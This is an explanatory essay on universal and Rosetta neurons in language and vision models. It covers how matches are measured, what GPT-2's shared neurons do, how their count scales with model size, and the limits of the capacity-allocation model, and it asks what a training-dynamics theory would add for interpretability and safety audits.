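# What a training-dynamics theory of universal neurons would offer interpretability and safety audits

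## What are universal neurons, and what would it mean to derive them from training?

A universal neuron is a unit inside a neural network that has a close counterpart in other, separately trained networks. The networks start from different random values, and nothing in the training procedure ties a unit in one to a unit in another, yet a small share of the units end up responding to the same inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by examining its parts, have described what many universal neurons respond to and found that the number of shared units grows along a regular curve as models get larger. Nobody has yet explained why such units appear by deriving them from the training process.

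### Neurons, features and superposition

Today's large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately, and the neurons sit there. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the output of such a layer, for a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$, as

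$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}.$$

Neuron $j$ is the $j$-th coordinate of the output vector of $\sigma$. Its activation is $a_j(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j)$, where $\mathbf{w}_j$ is row $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, adds a constant, and passes the result through a curve that keeps large positive values and maps large negative ones to roughly zero. Column $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ determines what the neuron adds to the hidden state when it is active. GPT-2 medium, a small model by today's standards, has 98,304 neurons.

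A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. One neuron in GPT-2 is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Interpretability researchers call this neuron monosemantic because it represents a single feature. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually think of a feature as a direction in the space of all activations, which may or may not line up with one neuron.

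The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the reading along its own arrow is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −½, which a later nonlinearity can set to zero. If two features are present together, the reading for each is ½ instead of 1. This error matters little if the features rarely occur together. With this arrangement, at least one of the two neurons responds to all three features.

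A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network used to undo this. It rewrites the original network's activations as a sum of directions. It learns many more directions than there are neurons, and a penalty keeps most of them unused for any given input. Each direction is a candidate feature, whether or not a single neuron represents it.

### How researchers decide that two neurons match

Reordering the neurons of a layer, along with their weights, leaves the layer's output unchanged. Neuron 512 in one model therefore has no reason to resemble neuron 512 in another, and anyone looking for counterparts has to search. Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seed, ran 100 million tokens of text through them and computed the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between the activations of every neuron $i$ in model $a$ and every neuron $j$ in each other model $m$. They then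 scored neuron $i$ by its excess correlation,

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{a,m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{a,m}\Big),$$

where $M$ is the set of other models and the barred term is the best match after a random rotation has mixed the neurons of each layer together. The subtraction matters, because a rotated layer carries much the same information in different coordinates. If neuron $i$ matched the mixtures as well as it matched real neurons, the two models would share information without sharing neurons. A score above 0.5 makes a neuron universal, and between 1 and 5 percent pass. Gurnee and colleagues concede that there is no principled place to put the cutoff.

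*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman, Efros and Shocher, 2023) uses a different test. Two neurons in different models form a Rosetta pair if each is the other's nearest neighbour by activation correlation. The test sets no margin, so a pair with a middling correlation can qualify if neither neuron has a better match. A neuron with a strong correlation can also fail if its best match correlates more strongly with another neuron. Counts from the two tests are therefore not interchangeable, though both tests look for shared neurons in the general sense of neurons with a close counterpart in a separately trained model.

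Two networks can also be similar without sharing any neurons. They may produce the same outputs, run the same algorithm, or represent the same information with different combinations of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish these levels of similarity and place shared neurons at the most concrete one, where individual components do the same specialised job. A theory of shared neurons would cover only that level.

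### An observed curve, a static account and a dynamical theory

Training begins with random weights, typically small numbers drawn from a bell curve. The training program measures how badly the network predicts its data (the loss $\mathcal{L}$), works out which small change to the weights $\theta$ would reduce the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction and repeats:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}),$$

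with $\eta$, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. In practice engineers use refinements of this rule. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients as architecture, data, task and learning rule (the last including the random start) and point out that all of them are in plain view. On their account a theory is hard to find because the ingredients interact in complicated ways, since nothing about them is hidden.

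Someone who says "we understand shared neurons" could mean three different things. The most modest is that we have observed a regularity. The number of Rosetta neurons roughly follows a power law in model size, growing more slowly than the model does. This regularity supports extrapolation, at least to models built in much the same way. Simon and colleagues note that physics often began like this, with Kepler's and Ohm's laws known well before the deeper principles that explain them. In deep learning, test loss also falls as a power law in compute, data and model size, and there is no agreed explanation of the exponents.

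A static account goes further and explains why a finished network should look the way it does. In the same way, one can calculate the shape of a soap film on a wire frame by minimizing its area, without following the film as it settles. The capacity-allocation model, the existing explanation of Rosetta neuron scaling, is a static account. It describes how a network would best divide a limited number of clean neurons among features of unequal importance, and it does not include time, the starting weights or the learning rate. It also assumes that separately trained models face the same ranking of features, which is uncomfortably close to what we want to explain.

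A dynamical theory starts from the data, the architecture, the initialisation and the optimiser, and derives what the network has learned at each moment. The standard small example is the deep linear network, a network with the nonlinearity $\sigma$ removed, whose learning Saxe and colleagues solved in 2014 for specially chosen starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. The task breaks up into separate patterns linking inputs to outputs, each with a strength $s$ that the data fix. In the two-layer case, with very small steps, the amount $u$ of a pattern that the network has learned obeys

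$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2\eta\,u\,(s-u).$$

From a small starting value $u_0$, $u$ grows slowly, then climbs steeply, then levels off at $s$. It reaches the halfway point at about $t = \ln(s/u_0)/(2\eta s)$. This expression contains everything a dynamical theory needs: the data through $s$, the initialisation through $u_0$, and the optimiser through $\eta$. The network learns strong patterns first, and halving the learning rate doubles the time each pattern takes. A static account of the network could give the end point $u=s$ but not the order in which the network learns the patterns.

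This example cannot produce universal neurons. Without $\sigma$, one can rotate the hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, so no individual neuron is special. The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which makes single neurons worth studying but also makes the equations hard. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a convenient nonlinearity, squaring, and studies a two-layer network that learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed $p$. Such networks develop wave-like weights with a single frequency and aligned phases, and the analysis aims to explain how those patterns emerge under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small training steps. The training data are the complete table of sums, whereas no complete dataset of this kind exists for English.

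For a language model, the statement to be proved would look something like this. Let $g$ be a function of the input, such as "the previous token contains a comma", and let $\theta_T$ be the weights after $T$ steps. Define

$$p(g) = \Pr\Big[\max_j\, \rho\big(a_j(\theta_T),\, g\big) \ge c\Big],$$

the probability, over random starting weights and the random order of the data, that the trained network contains some neuron whose correlation with $g$ is at least $c$. If $p(g)$ is close to one, nearly every training run produces a neuron for $g$. Deriving that neuron from training means calculating $p(g)$, or at least bounding it, from the four ingredients. Training many models and counting gives an estimate of $p(g)$, which is useful, but it is a measurement and no derivation. Whether anyone could do the calculation for a frontier model is a matter of dispute.

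### Who asked for a derivation, and what it might be good for

Researchers who extended the Rosetta test to language models of up to 30 billion parameters fitted the growth curve and offered the capacity-allocation model to explain it. In the closing discussion of their June 2026 paper, they write that deriving these phenomena from gradient-based training "remains an important next step". They say such an account could explain how shared structure arises from optimisation. It may also inform the design of training objectives or regularisers (penalty terms added to the loss) that shape how a network organises its representations as well as how low its loss goes.

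They claim no more for it than that, and promise neither transfer of findings between models nor help for safety audits. Their second reason is about building networks differently, which is a separate aim from understanding existing ones. Their further open questions include how universal neurons emerge during training and how they change in post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The language models they measured had not been through post-training.

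The larger hopes come from elsewhere, and they are three separate claims. One could come true while the others fail.

Interpreting a model by hand is slow, so researchers would save a great deal of labour if their results transferred to the next model. Gurnee and colleagues describe the hope, which they take from earlier work, of a "periodic table of neural circuits" that researchers could consult when studying a new model. They also note that if the details differ in every model, it makes little sense to spend so much labour on them. Simon and colleagues expect that a precise account of how representations converge would give confidence that theory developed in one setting holds in others, and they identify the choice of a similarity measure as the central difficulty. To support transfer, a dynamical theory would have to predict which changes of seed, data, size, architecture and post-training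 leave $p(g)$ high, so that a unit still recurs. A new seed is about the mildest of these changes, and an engineer who wants to use what is known about a neuron in one company's model to understand another company's model needs to know about much bigger ones.

**Prediction** would require the theory to specify, before the training run starts, either which units a model will contain or how many. The number is easier to predict, because one can estimate how many features will get their own neuron without being able to name any of them. It is also closer to what theorists are trying to produce. Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory deals mainly in coarse aggregate statistics, and they regard tracking individual parameters in practical systems as all but hopeless. Predicting which units will form is much harder, since it requires knowing which properties of the training text can be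 learned and how much each would help the network. Simon and colleagues count a theory of natural data among the field's open problems.

A **safety audit** is an examination of a model, by its developer or an outside party, for dangerous capabilities, hidden objectives or other unwanted behaviour. Auditors can test what the model does and, if they have access to its weights, look for internal signs of a problem. Simon and colleagues argue that it is hard to regulate a technology one cannot clearly describe, and they suggest that theory could help with oversight partly by putting interpretability on firmer ground. Their suggestion concerns deep learning theory in general, not shared neurons. A theory of shared neurons would help an auditor only if the functions $g$ it covers bear on safety. A neuron that responds to commas, for example, would not help an auditor find a hidden objective, even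 if it appeared in every model.

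## How many neurons are shared, and what do they do?

Gurnee and colleagues made the first count of shared neurons in language models. They deliberately chose the easiest case, models that differ only in their random seed, so their result is a rough ceiling for models that differ in more ways. The largest study since then covers several model families and sizes up to 30 billion parameters, but it uses a different matching test, and the choice of test strongly affects the count.

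### The two tests, step by step

Both tests start from the Pearson correlation between two neurons. To compute it, we subtract each neuron's mean activation over the text and divide by its standard deviation, then average the product of the two standardised activations over all tokens. The correlation equals 1 if the standardised activations match on every token, and it does not depend on how large the original activations are. For two copies of GPT-2 medium, the full table of correlations has $98{,}304^2$ entries, nearly ten billion.

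Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if it correlates more strongly with its best match in the other models than with the best match among random mixtures of their neurons, by more than 0.5 on average. For example, a neuron whose best match has a correlation of 0.8 is universal if the mixtures reach only 0.2, but not if they reach 0.4, because the excess falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

The second test comes from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which found common units among eight vision models, including classifiers and image generators. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. Models from different families split text into different tokens, so the team first kept only the token boundaries that both models share and averaged each neuron's activation over the text between them. They then kept the pairs of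 neurons that are mutual nearest neighbours, meaning that each is the neuron in its model that correlates most strongly with the other.

Duplicate neurons, like the missing minimum correlation, make Rosetta counts and universal counts hard to compare. If model $a$ has three nearly identical neurons for one word and model $m$ has only one, all three can pass Gurnee and colleagues' test, but only one can form a Rosetta pair.

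Without a minimum, one also has to worry about chance. Suppose the table for two models with $n$ neurons each held nothing but independent random numbers. Any given entry would be the largest of the $2n-1$ entries in its row and column with probability $1/(2n-1)$. There are $n^2$ entries, so about $n/2$ pairs would pass. Real correlations are not independent, and the chance level has to come from measurement. Dravid and colleagues measured it in two ways. They ran the procedure on untrained networks, which produced few matches and no growth with size. They also shuffled the text positions in one of two trained models, so that each neuron kept its own distribution of activations but no longer lined up with the other model's input. That left roughly 20 to 100 matches at each size, again without a trend. (The number is probably so far below $n/2$ because the neurons of one model correlate with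 each other, so that a few of them are the nearest neighbour of a great many.)

These controls rule out chance, but they can't replace a comparison with rotated layers, which Dravid and colleagues do not report. Two trained networks that held the same information in differently mixed coordinates would probably also produce more mutual matches on aligned text than on shuffled text. Even the best matches can be weak. *SharedSAE* (2026), which studies the use of one sparse-autoencoder dictionary for several language models, matched the raw coordinates of the hidden state across models by highest correlation and found a median absolute correlation of only 0.14. Those coordinates are not MLP neurons, which there is more reason to expect to line up, but the low figure shows why a minimum correlation for counting a match would be useful.

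### What the universal neurons in GPT-2 respond to

Gurnee and colleagues found that 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal, or about 1.3 percent. The share was 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small and 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, a small model from a family built for research on training. They suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but leave the question open. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons (12 layers of 3,072), but the first has about 1,530 universal neurons and the second about 460. The two models also differ in training data and in how they encode position, and only GPT-2 used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training.

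Whether a neuron has a counterpart in other models seems to be a fairly stable property of the neuron. When each universal neuron is matched to its most correlated neuron in each of the four other models, the highest and lowest of those four correlations differ by only 0.105 on average. Universal neurons usually have a large negative bias, so they are inactive on most inputs and strongly active on a few. Other neurons' activations, before the nonlinearity, roughly follow a normal distribution.

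To label the universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test marks every token as having or lacking some property, and the score is the fraction of the neuron's variance that this mark explains. Unigram neurons are the most common family. They respond to one word or piece of a word and sit mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to single letters, and 18 of the 26 letters of the English alphabet have a universal neuron. Previous-token neurons, such as the comma neuron, are most frequent in layers 4 to 6. Position neurons respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation, plurals and verb forms. Semantic neurons respond to a topic or a kind of document, such as places in Canada, medical abstracts or text in languages other than English. Semantic neurons were the hardest to test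 for automatically, so the list of them is surely incomplete.

A neuron's output weights determine how it affects the rest of the network. Many neurons in the second half of GPT-2 raise the probability of a coherent set of next tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Near the very end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set become more common. Oddly, these suppression neurons are most active when the next token belongs to the set. Gurnee and colleagues think combining several neurons with partly independent errors gives a better-calibrated estimate. The same order, with prediction first and suppression last, appears in all five seeds of GPT-2 medium and in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

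One neuron in the last layer has very large output weights that barely favour any token over another. It acts through layer normalisation, the step that rescales the hidden state before the model computes its predictions. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron at higher and higher values, the hidden state grew, the rescaling shrank everything else in it, and the predicted probabilities became more even while their ranking hardly changed. So the neuron seems to control how confident the model's prediction is. A second neuron, with nearly opposite output weights, had the reverse effect, and GPT-2 small contains a similar pair. Other neurons reduce the effect of attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) by steering the heads' attention to the marker that opens each text, which contains almost nothing to copy. Gurnee and colleagues found these roles by examining weights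 and intervening on activations, so their results are evidence that a role recurs, a weaker finding than a one-to-one match between neurons.

They also found far more near-duplicates than they expected, including 105 neurons for the opening marker alone. Few have almost identical weights, perhaps because the duplicates respond alike to a common feature but differently to rarer ones, or because the network averages out their errors.

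### When universal neurons appear, and what happens without them

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the rotated-layer test to saved copies of five GPT-2 small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, which is a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. They varied the cutoff as well:

| Training steps | Universal at cutoff 0.6 | Universal at cutoff 0.5 | Universal at cutoff 0.4 |
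|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the count, so any statement of how many neurons are universal is partly a statement about the cutoff. The trend over training is the same in each column. (The 5.71 percent does not conflict with the 4.16 percent that Gurnee and colleagues found in a finished GPT-2 small. Nandan and colleagues compared models two at a time instead of averaging over four partners, and used 5 million tokens, not 100 million.)

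Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early. At the first checkpoint, after 100,000 steps, the share of neurons that were universal was already 83 percent of the share at 300,000 steps, using the middle cutoff. Because the study has no earlier checkpoints, it cannot show when in the first 100,000 steps these neurons formed, or whether they formed suddenly or gradually. A dynamical theory has to describe that stretch of training.

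Universal neurons tend to stay universal. Over 80 percent of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and over 90 percent in the last two layers. The middle layers were less stable. Some of the losses may mean little, since a neuron with an excess correlation just above 0.5 can fall below that threshold after a tiny change in what it does.

Nandan and colleagues tested the universal neurons by ablation, setting their outputs to zero in a trained model. This caused a large rise in the loss and a large shift in the predicted probabilities. They report that removing the non-universal neurons changed very little, and they take this as strong evidence that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

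Taken literally, this is hard to believe. About 94 percent of the neurons are non-universal, so if removing them barely affected the model, it would be running on its attention layers and the remaining 6 percent of its MLP neurons. Redundancy, the usual explanation for a harmless ablation, doesn't readily explain this result. GPT-2 often has several routes to the same result, so one can make up for the loss of another, but removing all the non-universal neurons at once also removes any backups among them. The result would also be hard to reconcile with the superposition picture, in which the unshared neurons jointly represent most of the features.

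The ablation result may be much less dramatic than it sounds. Nandan and colleagues describe ablating universal and "control (non-universal)" neurons in their method, but all non-universal neurons in their results. They don't give the size of the control set. If it was a sample about as large as the universal set, the finding is only that the twentieth of the neurons chosen for being universal matters more than some other twentieth, which is quite plausible.

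Even then, universal neurons might matter more for reasons largely unrelated to being shared. They have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer, so zeroing one removes a bigger contribution. Zeroing neurons did by far the most damage in the first layer, which contains many unigram neurons and whose errors reach every later layer. Layer does not explain the whole difference, because Nandan and colleagues also compared the two groups within each layer and found that zeroing universal neurons did more damage. But they did not match the groups for size of weights, and setting a neuron to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. A cleaner experiment would compare equal numbers of universal and other neurons with similar weights from the same layers, and replace each activation with its average instead of zero.

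### How the count grows with model size

Dravid and colleagues counted Rosetta pairs in four families of language models (GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen-2.5) from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, using about 10 million tokens of text. They always paired models of similar size from different families, so the matched models differ in architecture details and often in training data as well as in seed. In vision they paired image generators with models that recognise or encode images, from 80 million to 5 billion parameters, on 50,000 generated images. For each pair of families they fitted

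$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of Rosetta pairs and $x$ the average number of neurons in the two models. The exponent $\alpha$ came out between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both language and vision.

An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more shared neurons, but that these make up a smaller fraction of all neurons. The language models range from about 40,000 neurons to about 2 million, a factor of 50. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the number of shared neurons grows by a factor of $50^{0.6} \approx 10.5$ over that range, and their fraction of all neurons falls to $50^{-0.4} \approx 0.21$ of its initial value. At the two ends of the measured range of exponents, the number would grow by a factor of 7 or 15.

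The fits have an $R^2$ (the fraction of the variation that the fitted line accounts for) of around 0.99. But each curve has only three to six model sizes, and $R^2$ tends to be high for any quantity that rises steadily over a wide range. For example, if the exponent fell from 0.8 at the smallest size to 0.4 at the largest, the growth would not follow a power law, but a straight line through five sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.99. The data therefore establish that the growth is slower than proportional and roughly regular. It is much less certain that the exponent stays constant, which matters for extrapolating the curve.

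Other checks support the result. When Dravid and colleagues loosened the rule so that two neurons match if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, the counts rose and the exponents stayed in about the same range. They also counted the neurons shared across three families at once, a stricter requirement, and found the same kind of curve.

In the earlier work, the share of universal neurons falls from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, as expected from the Rosetta curves, but their number also falls, from about 1,530 to 1,253. This suggests that the growth in number in the Rosetta curves may depend on counting weaker matches, though the earlier work doesn't refute that growth, since it covers only two model sizes and uses a different test. Recomputing the Rosetta curves with a minimum correlation could check this explanation. Apparently nobody has published such a check, or any independent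 replication or critique of the June 2026 counts.

### Larger models have more selective and more specialised shared neurons

Rosetta neurons are cleaner than other neurons, and the gap widens with model size, which one would not expect if the Rosetta test mainly picked up loose resemblances. For language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the direction of every token in the vocabulary to see whether a few tokens stood out. They measured this with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a small number of values lie far from the rest. The average for Rosetta neurons rises with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen-2.5, while the average for other neurons stays near zero. This measure favours neurons that act on particular tokens, so it can miss neurons with a different clear job, such as adjusting the model's overall confidence.

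For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activate a neuron most, with maps of where it is active, and asked whether one visual feature explains them all. The proportion of neurons judged monosemantic rises with model size among Rosetta neurons and falls among the rest. To test GPT-5.4's reliability, they had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is accurate enough to compare groups of neurons, but not to judge single ones. The judgement also depends on how finely one divides features. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if "mammal" counts as a feature, but two if each species is a separate feature.

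The subjects that Rosetta neurons respond to also change with model size. For each Rosetta neuron in Pythia, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activate it most and compared their mix of document types with that of the whole text collection. In larger models, code and mathematics are overrepresented in these passages, while general prose and conversation are underrepresented. The larger models did not see more code, since all the Pythia models trained on the same data mixture and the same number of tokens. Random samples of other neurons show no comparable shift. The same trend appears in Qwen-2.5.

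To find out how far one such neuron can be trusted, they used it as a filter. The material was a collection of functions in six programming languages, with JavaScript making up about 6 percent of the tokens. They chose a neuron from Pythia-6.9B that had responded to JavaScript in ordinary text, scored every function by the neuron's average activation, and kept the top scorers until they had as many tokens as the true JavaScript portion contains. For comparison they took an unshared neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript, a random selection, and the true JavaScript functions. Then they trained GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code (lower is better):

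| Selection | F1 against true JavaScript | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unshared neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

F1 combines how much of the selection is JavaScript with how much of the JavaScript ended up in the selection. The Rosetta neuron scores 0.98, nearly perfect, on a collection that wasn't used to choose it. The unshared neuron scores 0.09, but the gap is less informative than it looks, because the comparison covers only one neuron of each kind and the unshared one turned out to prefer web-related code in general, including PHP. So a shared neuron can be a very precise detector of a narrow domain, but nobody has measured how many are that precise.

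### DINOv3, where the curve breaks down

The one known exception to this pattern is DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. Its number of Rosetta neurons does not rise steadily with model size. Its predecessor, DINOv2, follows the usual curve, although the data cover only three sizes.

DINOv3's training includes additional constraints that push the network's intermediate representations to match statistics from earlier in the same training run. Dravid and colleagues suspect that these constraints change how features are arranged over neurons. They trained no models of their own, so they could not test this by removing the constraints and counting the shared neurons again.

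They infer more broadly that the scaling depends on data, architecture, optimisation and objective together. If the hypothesis about DINOv3 is correct, an added term in the training objective is enough to destroy the regularity, and a model's size and type of training data would not be enough to predict how many neurons it shares with others. Researchers could settle this by training the same vision model at several sizes, with and without the constraints, and counting the Rosetta neurons in each.

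## What does the present account of their scaling explain?

Dravid and colleagues explain the usual growth curve with the capacity-allocation model, in which features compete for clean neurons. DINOv3 departs from this curve. A short derivation from the model gives a power law with an exponent below 1, but the exponent depends heavily on the easily missed assumption that there is no upper limit on how clean a single neuron can become.

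### Importance, isolation and the budget

The model ranks features by importance and gives the feature of rank $r$ the weight

$$w_r = C\,r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1.$$

Importance here means how much the feature reduces the loss, which depends on how common it is and how well it predicts the next token. With $\beta = 2$, the tenth feature matters a hundredth as much as the first. The condition $\beta > 1$ keeps the total importance finite.

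The isolation score measures how cleanly one neuron carries a feature. Dravid and colleagues write the activation of neuron $j$ as a sum $\sum_r W_{jr} z_r$, where $z_r$ is the strength of feature $r$, standardised to variance 1. If the features are uncorrelated, feature $r$ contributes $W_{jr}^2$ to the neuron's variance. The score is the ratio of signal to interference,

$$s_r = \frac{W_{jr}^2}{\sigma_\infty^2 + \sum_{k \neq r} W_{jk}^2},$$

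for whichever neuron $j$ makes it largest. The constant $\sigma_\infty^2$ is a noise floor for variation that none of the features accounts for. A neuron that owes three quarters of its variance to one feature has a score of 3. Two features can't both score above 1 on the same neuron, because each would have to contribute more variance than the other. So if we count the features that score above some threshold $\tau > 1$, we are also counting neurons, and the model treats these as the shared ones.

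What a network gains from isolating a feature can be measured by how well it could infer $z_r$ from that one neuron. After rescaling, the neuron gives $z_r$ plus noise with variance $1/s_r$. If $z_r$ and the noise are both Gaussian, reading the neuron leaves a variance of $1/(1+s_r)$ and reduces the uncertainty by $\tfrac12\log(1+s_r)$. Raising $s_r$ from 0 to 1 halves the remaining variance. Halving it again takes a score of 3, and a third halving takes a score of 7, so each halving requires twice as large an increase in the score as the one before.

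The budget comes from a limit on activity. Dravid and colleagues assume that the average variance per neuron stays below a constant $C_h$ however large the network is. Since $s_r$ cannot exceed $W_{jr}^2/\sigma_\infty^2$, adding up over all features gives $\sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa = C_h/\sigma_\infty^2$. The whole problem is then

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0}\ \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N.$$

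At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. Otherwise we could do better by moving some from one feature to another. The marginal gain is $w_r/(1+s_r)$, and setting it equal to a constant gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad\text{for } r \le r_0,$$

and zero for all later ranks. The budget fixes the cutoff $r_0$. If we replace the sum over features by an integral from rank 1 to $r_0$, the budget becomes

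$$\kappa N = \frac{r_0^{\beta} - \beta r_0}{\beta - 1} + 1.$$

For large networks, the term $r_0^\beta$ dominates, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. A feature passes the threshold if its rank is at most $r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$, so the number of shared neurons also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

### An example with β = 2

When $\beta = 2$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\tau = 3$, the budget equation simplifies to $(r_0-1)^2 = N$, and the last shared feature has rank $r_0/2$.

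| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff $r_0$ | 101 | 1,001 |
| Shared neurons | about 50 | about 500 |
| Share of all neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Mean isolation of shared neurons | 197 | 1,997 |
| Median isolation of shared neurons | 14 | 15 |

A network with a hundred times as many neurons has ten times as many shared ones. (The integral is inaccurate for the first few ranks. Summing over whole ranks gives about 39 and 390 shared neurons, with the same tenfold growth.)

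Reproducing the measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 requires a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.0. This range is inferred from the same curve that the model is meant to explain. Any exponent below 1 would have corresponded to some $\beta$ above 1, so the good fit shows little more than that growth is slower than proportional. The model also doesn't explain why language and images, which presumably contain quite different features, should need the same range of $\beta$.

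### From isolation to a match between two networks

Nobody can observe isolation scores directly in a real network, so the model needs a link to correlations. Consider two separately trained networks whose cleanest neurons for the same feature have scores $s$ and $s'$. Each neuron carries the shared signal plus interference from other features. If the interference in one network is unrelated to that in the other, the correlation between the two neurons is

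$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}.$$

The correlation between the two neurons is 0.75 when both scores are 3, and about 0.61 when one of them drops to 1. Dravid and colleagues argue that the interference in different networks should be nearly unrelated because each network can mix a great many minor features in its own way. Two random mixtures from a large enough pool hardly overlap.

The Rosetta test has no correlation threshold, so $\tau$ doesn't correspond to any number in the experiment. Dravid and colleagues interpret mutual nearest-neighbour matching as a filter that mostly lets through well-isolated features. A looser matching rule raised their counts but left the exponents in about the same range. This fits their interpretation, because $\tau$ affects only the factor in front of the power law.

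The team also tested the model on synthetic data, with 1,024 to 131,072 neurons and six values of $\beta$ from 1.5 to 3. For each setting, they solved the allocation problem and built two artificial networks in which every feature with a positive score got its own neuron, with exactly the isolation calculated for it. The two networks shared feature strengths but had independent interference and noise. The matching procedure recovered counts that grew as $N^{1/\beta}$, and the exponents stayed within about 0.05 of the prediction when the team varied the budget, the number of features and the number of inputs.

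This is a useful check of the matching procedure, which could have missed many of the isolated neurons or added spurious pairs at a rate that changed with size. But it hardly tests the theory, because the simulation takes $r_0$, the number of neurons with a feature of their own, from the solution, where it already grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The simulation involves no training, so it could not have shown that real networks allocate their neurons differently. Testing the theory would mean training networks on artificial data with different known values of $\beta$, counting the matches, and checking whether the exponent varies as $1/\beta$.

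In the simulation, the exponents hardly changed even when there were only half as many features as neurons. Superposition in the usual sense, with more features than neurons, therefore does not cause the slower-than-proportional growth.

### The polarisation prediction concerns the average

Dravid and colleagues derive a second result from the same solution, which they call the Neuron Polarization Effect. The average isolation of the shared neurons grows as $N^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$, while that of the remaining features falls towards zero. They present the growing selectivity of Rosetta neurons in real networks as confirmation.

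In the example, the mean isolation rises tenfold, from 197 to 1,997, but the median barely changes. The score depends only on $r/r_0$, so a feature halfway down the list of shared features has nearly the same isolation in either network. Each feature becomes cleaner as the network grows, but new features join the bottom of the list, just above the threshold, and keep the median nearly constant. The mean rises because a few features at the top become much cleaner.

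The proportion of shared neurons above any fixed standard of cleanliness should therefore stay about the same at every size. In vision models, however, GPT-5.4 judged a larger proportion of Rosetta neurons to be monosemantic as size increased, which the scaling model does not predict. The language result is easier to reconcile with the scaling model, because a few extreme neurons can raise average kurtosis. Comparing median kurtosis across sizes would show whether that happened.

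The model could also explain why shared neurons shift towards code and mathematics, because larger networks reach further down the ranking. But nobody has measured the ranking, so we can't check whether code and mathematics are further down it.

### Why the exponent is below 1

If we sum over whole ranks, the top-ranked feature takes about 60 percent of the isolation budget with $\beta = 2$ and about a third with $\beta = 1.4$. Its score therefore grows in proportion to $N$. With a fixed noise floor, the variance of its neuron must grow just as fast, which means increasing about fiftyfold relative to the average neuron over the measured range of sizes. This is possible in the model because Dravid and colleagues limit only the average variance.

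Suppose no feature can score above 10. The important features then use little of the budget, and the rest goes to less important ones. With the same $\beta$, $\kappa$ and $\tau$, a network with 10,000 neurons now has about 1,080 shared neurons and one with a million has about 108,000. That is about 11 percent at both sizes, so the number of shared neurons grows in proportion to network size. The exponent $1/\beta$ therefore requires the most important features to take a constant share of the budget as it grows. Researchers could check this by finding the neurons for a few very common features at each size and comparing their variance with the average.

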